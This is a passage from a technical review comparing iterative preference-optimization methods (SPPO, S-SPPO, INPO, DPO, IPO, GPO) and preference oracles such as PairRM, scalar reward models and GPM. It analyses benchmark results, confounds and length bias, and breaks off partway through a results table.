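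Snorkel's result also affects a comparison with Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which gained 11.8 points of length-controlled win rate in three rounds with the DPO loss and GPT-4-Turbo as the oracle. DPO with PairRM gained 5.2 points in one group's runs and 9.3 in the other's, and SPPO gained 11.4. With the same loss, the apparent advantage of GPT-4-Turbo over PairRM is therefore 2.5 or 6.6 points, depending on which group's DPO result is used. DNO also trained on text that GPT-4-Turbo wrote and started from a weaker model, which may have had more room to improve.

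### Reranking compared with training

In the earlier reranking experiment, using PairRM to choose among 16 responses from the untrained Mistral model raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.3 points, nearly half of SPPO's total gain of 11.4 points.

After three rounds of training, Wu and colleagues' DPO model scores 22.30%, no better than the original model with reranking (22.45%), and their IPO model scores lower. SPPO scores 6.1 points higher than the reranked original. The trained models still have the advantage of needing only one response per prompt, whereas reranking needs 16 and runs PairRM on them every time.

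The 5.3 points don't measure a fixed contribution from the oracle, with the objective contributing the rest. Reranking is more selective than training because it chooses among 16 responses instead of five, but it can only choose responses that the original model would already write. Training can move the policy to better responses than any of those 16, and also to responses that PairRM overrates. Overrating has much less room to develop when reranking 16 samples, and PairRM's choices did improve the scores there. The decline of DPO and IPO after their early rounds is therefore more likely due to PairRM's errors on the new responses than to a general inability to recognize good ones.

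### PairRM as judge and the cost of using it for selection

Wu and colleagues also had PairRM judge the trained models against each other. For all three methods, it preferred later rounds to earlier ones. It ranked SPPO above IPO after the first two rounds, but below it after the third. GPT-4's judgements on AlpacaEval give the opposite result.

Wu and colleagues attribute the reversal to a length bias in PairRM that IPO exploited. The response lengths support this explanation. IPO's average response grew by 57% in the second round, when its raw win rate rose by 2.6 points and its length-controlled win rate fell by 2.7. By the end, its responses were 28% longer than SPPO's.

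Length can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4 Turbo tends to favour long answers too, yet IPO also trails SPPO on raw win rate, by 8.5 points. Snorkel's responses are nearly as long as the final IPO model's (2,736 characters against 2,760), but its raw win rate is 7.8 points higher. IPO's responses must have become worse in some other way that PairRM either didn't penalise or rewarded.

PairRM, the oracle, ranked IPO's final model highest, and IPO did poorly only when a different judge compared the models. SPPO's advantage in this experiment may therefore be that it exploits the oracle's flaws less. Wu and colleagues credit the more robust regularization of the multiplicative-weights update, but a lower learning rate or fewer rounds might have given IPO the same protection. With a more accurate oracle, IPO's stronger optimization could have been an advantage.

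The bias also matters because Wu and colleagues chose the hyperparameters using PairRM's win rates on held-out prompts. Holding out prompts prevents a model from scoring well by memorizing the training prompts, but a model that writes longer answers will also do so on new prompts. If PairRM scores longer answers too highly, this selection favours settings that produce them. Among the finished models, anyone choosing by PairRM's win rates would have picked the third round of DPO over the second, even though the third scored 1.9 points lower on AlpacaEval, and the final IPO model over SPPO, even though IPO scored 8.5 points lower.

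This is another possible explanation for SPPO's lead over the paper's own baselines. Each objective ran with the settings that scored best under PairRM, and those may have been closer to the best settings for SPPO than for DPO or IPO. Using an independent judge to select the settings for all three would have tested this.

### Later changes to the objective

Two later papers change SPPO's loss. *Game-Theoretic Regularized Self-Play Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tang et al., 2025) adds an explicit penalty for moving away from a reference model. *RSPO* (2025) describes the same method in more detail and writes the loss as a squared self-play error plus a weighted regularization term, so setting the weight to zero recovers the unregularized method.

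Tang and colleagues report that adding two KL penalties to SPPO raised its length-controlled win rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct from 28.53% to 35.44%. The forward KL divergence, which is large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference model often gives, made responses shorter. The reverse KL divergence, which is the one in the usual RLHF objective, raised the raw win rate. If the runs used the same oracle, regularization added 6.9 points, which is more than SPPO's lead over any of the DPO models. This gain is also consistent with the earlier calculation that a biased oracle calls for a stronger penalty. But DPO and IPO can also use such a penalty, and the gain over plain SPPO doesn't show that they would benefit less from it.

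S-SPPO, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps PairRM and changes the loss in two ways. The first deals with PairRM's strong preferences between similar responses. It shrinks the target for both members of a pair towards one half, according to their similarity $S$:

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - S)\big(\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

For example, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.58 if the two responses have a similarity of 0.8. Randomly flipping 40% of labels would cause the same shrinkage, but here the amount varies from pair to pair. The method never changes which response is preferred, so it can't correct PairRM's choice of the wrong winner. It also offers little protection against length bias, because a long answer and a short one with different content would keep most of their margin.

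The second change adds a term that pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the winner and the loser. Chen and colleagues worry that if many targets are close to one half, the policy will stop distinguishing between different responses.

In an experiment that compares objectives and oracles, the first change should be classified at least partly as a change of oracle. It alters the preference probabilities before they enter the loss, and training PairRM to be less confident about similar responses could have much the same effect. The choice of training responses still depends on the original PairRM scores.

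Chen and colleagues report the following results after three rounds. They used two AlpacaEval configurations, which differ in the version of the GPT-4 judge.

| Benchmark | Mistral, SPPO | Mistral, S-SPPO | Llama 3, SPPO | Llama 3, S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled (original judge) | 28.53 | 30.84 | 38.77 | 40.95 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled (newer judge) | 34.90 | 36.13 | 44.79 | 47.46 |
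| AlpacaEval, raw (newer judge) | 39.46 | 40.26 | 46.84 | 52.19 |
| MT-Bench | 7.59 | 7.66 | 7.93 | 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard | 23.3 | 23.9 | 29.8 | 31.5 |

S-SPPO has the higher score in every row, but the length-controlled gains are 1.2 to 2.7 points, about one standard error or less. Changing the judge's configuration adds 6.4 points to the Mistral SPPO model's score, more than any of these gains and more than SPPO's original lead over DPO. Part of that increase may come from the responses, since Chen and colleagues sampled new ones from the released SPPO model and these were longer on average than the originals. The paper describes the Mistral result as doubling the starting model's length-controlled win rate from 14.72%, but that is the raw rate. The length-controlled rate is 17.11%, so the increase is 80%.

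Chen and colleagues also describe a "severe performance collapse" in SPPO, because the Llama model's Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 between the first and third rounds. On 500 questions, a drop of 1.2 points is well within the margin of error. The model's MT-Bench score also fell by 0.08, but its AlpacaEval score rose by 7 points. These figures are consistent with some over-optimization but are weak evidence of a collapse.

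Their ablation, which removes one change at a time, suggests that the adjusted targets matter more than the representation term. With the newer judge, the Llama model's length-controlled win rate was 44.79% with neither change, 46.16% with only the adjusted targets, 45.20% with only the representation term and 47.46% with both. The result with neither change is identical to that of the SPPO model Wu and colleagues had released, so the baseline is evidently that model and not a new run.

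That matters because the two groups chose checkpoints differently. Wu and colleagues kept the model from the first epoch of each round, while Chen and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. This difference could have helped or hurt S-SPPO. A new SPPO run with the same selection rule would have removed the difference. Another run that shrank all margins equally would have shown whether similarity matters or smaller targets are enough.

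Chen and colleagues predict that with a flawless oracle, the differences between advanced preference-optimization methods would largely disappear, because many of them lie in how the methods handle an oracle's mistakes. In the table of four models, this would be a negative interaction. The results with PairRM are compatible with the prediction, since the three objectives were nearly equal after one round and separated as the policies moved further from the original model. Chen and colleagues used only PairRM in their training runs, so they did not test the prediction. Later experiments also trained SPPO with stronger oracles.

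## Iterative Nash Policy Optimization: a scalar reward model against a pairwise preference model

Zhang and colleagues trained all four combinations in the earlier table, using their own game method, Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), and iterative DPO, each with a scalar reward model and with a pairwise preference model. INPO scored well above iterative DPO with both oracles, and changing the oracle affected scores less. But the two oracles were close in strength, and most of INPO's lead also appears with the scalar model, whose preferences can't contain cycles.

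### A loss that needs only binary labels

INPO uses the same kind of mirror-descent update as Nash-MD, with the current policy as the opponent. The target for the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_t)/\eta}, \qquad \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}\, \pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the KL coefficient and a larger $\eta$ means a smaller step. For two responses the normalizers cancel, which leaves a condition on the policy's log-odds relative to the mixture:

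$$h_t(\pi; y, y') = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y)} - \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y')} = \frac{P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)}{\eta}.$$

Estimating the win rates on the right takes many comparisons, and SPPO compares every response with every other to get them. Zhang and colleagues replace the right-hand side with a constant, $c = 1/(2\eta)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{INPO}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big(h_t(\pi; y_w, y_l) - c\big)^2.$$

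Computing this loss requires only the label of which response won. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization proves that the loss has the same minimum as one with the true win rates if both responses are independent samples from the current policy. If A beats B 70% of the time, the target for A over B is $+1/(2\eta)$ in 70% of labels and $-1/(2\eta)$ in the other 30%, which averages $0.2/\eta$. A least-squares fit to such targets over all pairs changes each response's log-probability, relative to the mixture, by its average win rate divided by $\eta$, plus a constant.

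The same fit cancels cycles within a round. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and the policy gives all three equally often. The target for each pair is a change of $0.2/\eta$ in the log-odds, but the three changes around the cycle must add up to zero for any policy, so the best fit leaves the log-odds unchanged. As with SPPO, cycles can affect training only between rounds, when the policy's new responses shift the win rates.

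With $\tau = 0$, INPO is IPO with the current policy as the reference model, and with $\tau = \eta$ it is IPO with the starting model as the reference. Zhang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.005 and $\tau$ to $\eta/3$, so the reference is one third starting model and two thirds current policy. IPO performed worse than DPO in the PairRM experiments of Wu and colleagues, so a squared loss doesn't guarantee a good result.

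### Two oracles from one project

Both oracles come from the RLHF Workflow project. Dong and colleagues built them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained each for one epoch on the same mix of all the open preference datasets they had collected. These include UltraFeedback and added data on code, mathematics and safety. The preferred answer tends to be shorter in some of the added datasets, which may be why their reward model has only a weak length bias. Hosseini and colleagues chose the pairwise model as one of their two oracles in 2026.

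The unweighted average of the four RewardBench categories is 84.7 for the scalar model and 87.1 for the pairwise one. Ye and colleagues made the same comparison on two base models:

| Base model | Oracle | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Scalar | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Pairwise | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
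| Llama 3 8B | Scalar | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pairwise | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 87.1 |

Switching from a scalar to a pairwise model adds about 2 points to the RewardBench average, and switching from the smaller to the larger base model adds about 12. Zhang and colleagues' experiment therefore covers only a narrow range of oracle strength, at least as measured by RewardBench. The pairwise models may also be stronger than these scores suggest, because Ye and colleagues tuned the data mixture and hyperparameters mainly for the scalar model, using more than 2,000 hours of GPU time, and reused most of the settings for the pairwise one.

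The pairwise model takes both answers as input together, which may make it easier to detect the step where one solution goes wrong. This could explain its lead in reasoning even if the preferences contain no cycles.

### How the tournament selects pairs

The policy generates eight responses for each prompt. With the scalar model, Zhang and colleagues take the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. With the pairwise model, they run the eleven-comparison knockout tournament and keep the resulting pair only if its winner beats its loser in the final match.

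If an oracle's judgements fit a single ranking, a knockout always finds the best and worst responses, so running the tournament with the scalar model would select the same pairs as the scalar procedure, apart from ties. The two procedures therefore differ only where the pairwise model's judgements do not fit a single ranking.

The filter at the end removes some of those contradictions. The tournament's winner has beaten every other first-round winner, directly or through a chain of results, and the tournament's loser lost to one of them in the first round. If the loser then beats the winner, the results form a cycle. Each pair the filter discards is therefore evidence of a cyclic preference, leaving aside ties and judgements that depend on the order of the answers. INPO with the pairwise oracle never trains on those pairs, although other cycles among the eight responses can go unnoticed.

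Selecting extremes also breaks the condition for the proof about binary labels. The best and worst of eight are not independent samples, and the winner always receives the full target of $1/(2\eta)$, or 100, however much better it is than the loser. The theorem linking the loss to the Nash policy therefore does not apply to the training runs.

### The four combinations

All the runs lasted three rounds and started from the same supervised model, which Dong and colleagues had fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues also trained SPPO with the pairwise preference model. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

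| Model | Oracle | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Scalar | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Pairwise | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | Scalar | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | Pairwise | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

The effects follow by subtraction:

| Change | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
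|---|---|---|
| Scalar to pairwise, with iterative DPO | +0.2 | +5.4 |
| Scalar to pairwise, with INPO | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Iterative DPO to INPO, with the scalar model | +9.3 | +10.5 |
| Iterative DPO to INPO, with the pairwise model | +14.1 | +8.2 |
| Main effect of the oracle | +2.6 | +4.3 |
| Main effect of the objective | +11.7 | +9.4 |
| Interaction | +4.8 | −2.3 |

The standard error of a main effect, counting only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions, is about 1.7 points on AlpacaEval and 2.1 on Arena-Hard. The objective's effect is far larger than the standard error on both benchmarks. The oracle's effect is about 1.5 standard errors on one and 2 on the other. On MT-Bench, the oracle's main effect (0.12) is slightly larger than the objective's (0.10), but both are too small to mean much.

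This is the strongest case for a game objective among the published comparisons with iterative DPO. All four cells use the same starting model and prompts, and the smallest gain from the objective (8.2) is larger than the largest gain from the oracle (5.4). Length doesn't explain the result, because INPO improved both the length-controlled AlpacaEval score and the Arena-Hard score, which has no length control. When Dong and colleagues trained iterative DPO with a penalty of 0.001 reward points per character, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 31.3 to 38.1, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1.

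The case for general preferences is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues say the pairwise model's better results demonstrate "the importance of considering general preferences" without the Bradley-Terry assumption. But DPO, which is derived using that assumption, also gains 5.4 points on Arena-Hard from the pairwise model. Arena-Hard consists mostly of technical questions, and the pairwise model judges code and mathematics more accurately, which is the simpler explanation for the better results.

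If INPO benefited from preference cycles, its lead should be larger with the pairwise model, which can represent them, than with the scalar model, which cannot. The lead is larger by 4.8 points on AlpacaEval, about 1.4 standard errors, but smaller by 2.3 points on Arena-Hard. With the scalar model, INPO still leads by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. At least two thirds of its AlpacaEval lead with the pairwise model must therefore come from something other than cycles.

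The choice of oracle can matter more than its small effect here suggests. Dong and colleagues trained iterative DPO with UltraRM-13B, whose RewardBench average of 67.3 is 17 points below that of their own reward model. The resulting policy scored 20.7 on AlpacaEval and 24.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 31.3 and 29.1 when they used their own model. This wider gap between oracles changed the AlpacaEval score by 10.6 points, nearly as much as the objective did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

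### What could explain INPO's lead with a scalar oracle

One candidate is the KL penalty towards the starting model. Zhang and colleagues tested it by setting $\tau$ to zero, which leaves only the penalty for moving away from the current policy:

| Oracle | KL penalty towards the starting model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | no | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
| Scalar | yes | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
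| Pairwise | no | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| Pairwise | yes | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

The penalty helps in all six comparisons, but by only 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on the two win-rate benchmarks, which is within one standard error. Without it, INPO still beats iterative DPO on AlpacaEval by 7.1 points with the scalar model and 13.1 with the pairwise model. It also beats SPPO by 8.8 points, although both methods then address the same unregularized game with the same oracle. That gap is twice SPPO's lead over iterative DPO, so the game itself is a poor explanation for INPO's score.

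The shape of the loss is more promising. DPO's pull on a pair weakens quickly once the policy ranks the two responses correctly. With the KL coefficient of 0.1 that Dong and colleagues used, the pull falls to 24% of its initial strength when the log-odds of winner over loser have risen by 20. INPO targets a rise of 100, so its pull is still at 80% at that point. The KL coefficients also differ. For closely matched responses, INPO's $\tau$ of 0.0017 corresponds to about 0.007 in reward maximization, a fifteenth of DPO's 0.1. If Zhang and colleagues kept the project's default for DPO, INPO could move the policy much further from the starting model than DPO could.

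Iterative DPO and INPO also use different reference models. In the RLHF Workflow recipe, iterative DPO measures change from the starting model, even in the third round. INPO measures it mostly from the current policy, so each round can build on the last. Running DPO with a lower KL coefficient, and with the current policy as its reference, would separate the effects of these two settings from the effect of the squared loss without making DPO a game method.

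Ye and colleagues compared the two losses more directly, though offline. They trained one model with DPO and another with IPO's squared loss on the same pairs of responses, using an 8-billion-parameter pairwise preference model as the oracle. The IPO model beat the DPO model 59% of the time according to that oracle, but GPT-4, an independent judge, gave them nearly identical raw win rates on AlpacaEval, 9.36% and 9.33%. They tried three KL coefficients for IPO and only one for DPO. The ordinary form of IPO, which sums log-probabilities over the whole response, usually failed to converge, so they averaged them per token instead.

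Tuning could also account for part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of $\eta$ for INPO, but they ran iterative DPO and SPPO from public code and don't mention tuning either. They also don't say how they chose the best $\eta$. If they used benchmark scores and all five runs were equally good, picking the highest would add about 2 AlpacaEval points by chance. The larger risk is that the default settings for DPO and SPPO were some way from the best ones.

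### How strong was the DPO baseline?

Dong and colleagues had already trained the same starting model by iterative DPO with the same scalar oracle. Their scores differ from those in the later paper in opposite directions before and after training:

| Iterative DPO, scalar oracle | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | Arena-Hard before | Arena-Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 10.2 | 31.3 | 5.6 | 29.1 |
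| Zhang and colleagues | 16.0 | 28.3 | 10.2 | 24.2 |

The original run gained 21.1 points on AlpacaEval and 23.5 on Arena-Hard, while the rerun gained 12.3 and 14.0. Replacing the rerun's final scores with the original ones reduces INPO's lead with the scalar model to 6.3 and 5.6 points. Adding the original gains to the rerun's starting scores instead gives 37.1 and 33.7, almost the same as INPO's 37.6 and 34.7. Gains don't transfer exactly between evaluation set-ups, since a change in formatting could help an untrained model more than a trained one. Even so, the rerun may have understated what iterative DPO can do.

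The higher-scoring model that Dong and colleagues chose not to present came close to INPO's best results, with 44.8 on AlpacaEval and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but did much worse on academic tests. INPO with the pairwise oracle avoided this drop, averaging 60.0% on six academic tests, against 58.8% for iterative DPO and 55.5% for the starting model. Most of its advantage over DPO came from TruthfulQA and from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. These academic results favour INPO and don't depend on GPT-4's judgments.

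A better starting model narrows the gap. Zhang and colleagues repeat the comparison in their appendix with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. They don't name the oracle, but it was presumably the pairwise preference model, because they say SPPO requires it.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.8 | 35.4 | 39.2 | 41.8 |
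| Arena-Hard | 21.2 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 42.5 |
| MT-Bench | 7.97 | 8.35 | 8.42 | 8.43 |

INPO's lead over iterative DPO is now 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and 5.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 14.1 and 8.2 when training started from the supervised model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier preference training leaves less room for improvement. On AlpacaEval, iterative DPO ends 6.9 points higher when it starts from the better model, while INPO ends 0.8 points lower. A more specific possibility is that INPO reached the same ceiling from both starting points and DPO needed more training to get there.

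The SPPO result also allows a rough comparison of oracles. Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train the same instruction-tuned model with PairRM, which is a twentieth of the size of the pairwise model here. Their policy scored 38.8 on AlpacaEval, against 39.2 for the policy trained with the larger oracle. On Arena-Hard, Chen and colleagues report 29.8 for the PairRM policy, against 37.9 for the policy trained with the larger oracle. This 8.1-point difference may not be due to the oracle alone, because the prompts also differed, and the RLHF Workflow set contains more mathematics and code.

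### Reruns by other groups

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) trained INPO from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the published settings and obtained 41.5 on AlpacaEval, close to the original 41.8. This confirms INPO's score but doesn't show whether the original DPO runs were as good as they could be.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more informative rerun in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with a newer scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and ran each configuration three times. Besides INPO, they tested XPO, which adds a term to the DPO loss to encourage exploration. The table gives means and standard deviations across runs, with $\eta$ in the notation used here.

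| Method | $\eta$ | AlpacaEval 2.0 (GPT-4 Turbo) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6 | 36.4 |
| XPO | – | 40.8 ± 0.6 | 45.3 ± 2.6 |
| INPO | 0.0075 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 50.8 ± 1.9 |
| INPO | 0.0038 | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 48.6 ± 2.0 |
| INPO | 0.0019 | 39.6 ± 1.8 | 38.7 ± 2.4 |
| INPO | 0.0009 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 17.7 ± 5.4 |

At its best setting, INPO leads XPO by 5.1 points on AlpacaEval and 5.5 on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval gap is many times the variation between runs, so INPO's advantage over a DPO-style method with a scalar oracle is probably real. Both gaps are about half the 9.3 and 10.5 points in the original experiment. However, XPO differs from plain iterative DPO in that it draws half of its candidate responses from the unchanged starting model, which could make it a weaker or a stronger baseline.

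The same table suggests that tuning matters a lot. Lowering $\eta$ from 0.0075 to 0.0009 lowers INPO's score by 19 points on AlpacaEval and 33 on Arena-Hard, leaving it below the untrained model on both. The oracle, the prompts and the underlying game stay the same, although the KL coefficient falls along with $\eta$. No change of oracle or objective in the original experiment had an effect that large. Nan and colleagues also tested their own variant, which rewards the policy for staying close to its recent responses and trains an adversary to find informative ones. At the lowest $\eta$, it scored 47.9 on AlpacaEval, 21 points above INPO with the same scalar oracle.

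INPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score by 17.0 points in the original experiment and by 17.2 points with the newer scalar model. A pairwise oracle is evidently not necessary for gains of that size. The two papers used different prompts and reported different scores for the starting model, so the gains may be similar by coincidence.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* found a smaller advantage for a related game method, Nash Prox, on Google's Gemma 3 4B with prompts from the RLHF Workflow project. Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons against online DPO and 56.3% against online IPO, each with a margin of error of 1.7 points. According to the paper, Nash Prox differs from online IPO in practice mainly by adding a penalty that keeps the policy near a second, target model. Such a penalty can also be added to DPO.

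## The General Preference Model: changing oracle type, oracle size and objective

INPO's two oracles differed in type but had almost the same RewardBench average. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of oracles in *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models*. This group is not the Zhang and colleagues who developed INPO, though two of its members had worked on SPPO. They trained a scalar reward model and a new kind of oracle, the general preference model (GPM), on the same data at two sizes. They then used each of the four oracles with both SPPO and their own objective, training eight policies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

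GPM was more accurate than the scalar model on RewardBench at both sizes. But its policies produced longer answers and had lower length-controlled win rates in all four matched pairs. Switching to the larger oracle or to the new objective raised some length-controlled scores and lowered others.

### How GPM scores a pair

A scalar reward model places each response on a line. GPM turns each response into an embedding, a list of $2k$ numbers scaled so that the whole vector has length 1. The numbers come in $k$ pairs, or blocks. With a single block, every response is a point on a circle, and the score for $y_i$ over $y_j$ is

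$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = v_i^{(2)} v_j^{(1)} - v_i^{(1)} v_j^{(2)} = \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

where $\theta$ is the response's angle on the circle. Exchanging the two responses reverses the sign of the score and changes nothing else, a property called skew-symmetry. Models such as PairRM that read both responses together lack this guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues note that their output still depends heavily on the order even after random shuffling in training.

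Suppose A is at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°. A's lead over B is $\sin 120° = 0.87$, B's lead over C is the same, and C's lead over A is $\sin(-240°)$, which is also 0.87. The logistic function turns each lead into a preference of 70%, so three points on one circle reproduce the earlier ring in which every response beats the next 70% of the time. If all the responses lie within half a circle, the one with the larger angle always wins and there are no cycles.

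With more blocks, the total score is a weighted sum of the blocks' scores, and the model computes the weights from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues hope that different blocks will represent different qualities, such as correctness and style, whose importance varies between prompts. They prove that with enough blocks the embeddings can reproduce any table of pairwise scores. For six responses, three blocks are enough if the vectors can have any length.

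The code on Hugging Face's *General Preference Representation Model (GPM)* page, where the group released its smaller GPM, makes the block weights add up to one, so scores stay between −1 and 1. Training divides the scores by a temperature of 0.1, so the log-odds of a preference can range from −10 to 10. At that temperature, each preference in the ring above would be 99.98%, and the model would need a second block to express a ring with milder preferences. It could put most of each vector's length into that second block, with A, B and C all pointing the same way there, which adds nothing to the score.

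GPM is also cheap to use. Comparing eight responses takes eight evaluations, as with a scalar model and fewer than INPO's knockout tournament needs.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues trained both types of oracle on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork Reward Data Collection. The smaller oracles use Gemma-2B-it and the larger ones Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the two sizes also differ in model family. For each size, the table lists the GPM with the highest average among four embedding dimensions.

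| Oracle | Dimensions | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 2B | 1 | 67.32 | 63.37 | 85.68 | 83.04 | 74.85 |
| GPM, 2B | 6 | 79.61 | 75.66 | 85.27 | 88.61 | 82.29 |
| Scalar, 8B | 1 | 88.55 | 85.75 | 91.49 | 96.47 | 90.56 |
| GPM, 8B | 8 | 93.58 | 87.50 | 91.08 | 95.44 | 91.90 |

GPM leads by 7.4 points at 2B and 1.3 at 8B. Choosing the best dimension by its benchmark score slightly inflates its lead, but even the worst of the four dimensions leads by 5.5 points at 2B and 0.8 at 8B.

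Cycles are unlikely to explain this lead. RewardBench consists mostly of isolated pairs, with one good and one bad response to a prompt, and a single pair can't form a cycle. Almost any set of such judgements is consistent with some scalar reward. The extra numbers may make the model easier to train, or the tuning may have favoured GPM, since Zhang and colleagues chose its temperature of 0.1 on a validation set but gave the scalar model the standard value of 1.

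Other training details matter at least as much as the type of oracle. In an earlier version of the paper, a 2B GPM with the same design and six dimensions averaged 73.0, 9.3 points below the 2B GPM in the later version and also below the later scalar model. The earlier model's learning rate was five times as high, though this may not be the only difference. The earlier version also tests 16 variants of the 8B GPM, with and without the prompt-dependent weights and the scaling to unit length. Their averages range from 90.7 to 92.2, a spread slightly wider than the gap between the GPM and the scalar model at that size.

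### The constructed cycles

To test the models directly on cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates every response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They created cycles by changing which rating decided each pair. In the first dataset, for example, honesty decides one comparison, truthfulness the next and helpfulness the third. They trained 2B models of both types for 50 passes through the data and tested them on other pairs from the same dataset.

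| Criteria in the cycle | Scalar model | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

When preferences among three responses form a cycle, any ranking gets one or two of the three comparisons right, so a scalar model can't score more than 66.7%. The scalar model comes within about 5 points of that ceiling on three of the four datasets. Zhang and colleagues describe it as behaving like a random guess, but that is true only of the third dataset.

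The test confirms that GPM can learn cycles when the data contain them. It cannot be used to estimate how often cycles occur in ordinary preference data, because the researchers selected and labelled the pairs to produce cycles. A person who judged every pair by one criterion, or by the same weighted average of all four, would not have produced these cycles.

Zhang and colleagues also give examples meant to show that cycles can arise without a change of criteria. In one, three responses, A, B and C, describe the history of an arts centre in Mississippi. Zhang and colleagues argue that A beats B because it is more accurate, that some evaluators prefer B to C because B describes the right institution, and that others prefer C to A because C is thorough. These are possible reasons rather than recorded choices, and they come from different evaluators. The ratings printed with the example don't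 form a cycle either. C has the highest total and beats each of the others on more criteria than it loses, so a scalar model could make the right choice. B also has a higher truthfulness rating than A, 5 against 3, although A is supposed to be more accurate.

### From win rates to log-odds

The new objective, General Preference Optimization (GPO), has the same form as SPPO, which fits the change in each response's log-probability to a target by least squares. SPPO's target is proportional to the response's average win rate minus one half. GPO replaces this with the average score,

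$$\hat s(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(y \succ y_k), \qquad \text{target} = \frac{\hat s(y)}{\beta},$$

where $s$ is on the log-odds scale, $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the sampled responses and $\beta$ controls the step size. As in SPPO, a constant stands in for the normalizer, here zero.

The two targets differ most when preferences are strong. Suppose a response beats each of four others 70% of the time. Counting the comparison with itself, its average win rate is 0.16 above one half and its average log-odds are 0.68. If it wins 99% of the time instead, these figures rise to 0.39 and 3.68, making SPPO's target about 2.5 times as large and GPO's 5.4 times as large. GPO's target therefore does not level off as a win-rate objective does, so an oracle's extreme mistakes can affect it more.

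With a scalar oracle, each round of GPO is a step of ordinary reward maximization with a penalty for leaving the current policy, so GPO isn't really a game objective. The log-odds between two responses are then the difference of their rewards, so $\hat s(y)$ is the response's own reward minus the average reward of the samples. For responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the scores are 1, 0 and −1. Ye and colleagues pointed out that a game with log-odds as the payoff reduces to reward maximization in this way. The experiment has no iterative DPO baseline, but the two policies trained by GPO with a scalar model partly fill that role.

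With GPM, averaging cancels a symmetric cycle within a round, as it does in SPPO and INPO. The richer oracle can still change the policy through cycles with unequal averages and through any judgement that doesn't involve a cycle.

Changing the oracle also changes the size of GPO's steps. GPM's scores have a fixed upper limit, while a scalar model's rewards do not, so the same $\beta$ can produce a stronger update with one type of oracle than with the other. Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorem relies on this limit and applies to the average of many policies rather than to the third policy.

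### The eight policies

Training followed the SPPO recipe, with UltraFeedback prompts divided into three rounds. The group's Hugging Face page for one of the policies, *SPPO-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-GPM-2B*, lists a step-size parameter $\eta$ of 1,000. The table shows results after the third round, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Oracle | Objective | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
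|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.07 | 23.34 | 1,959 |
| Scalar, 2B | SPPO | 40.01 | 42.12 | 2,136 |
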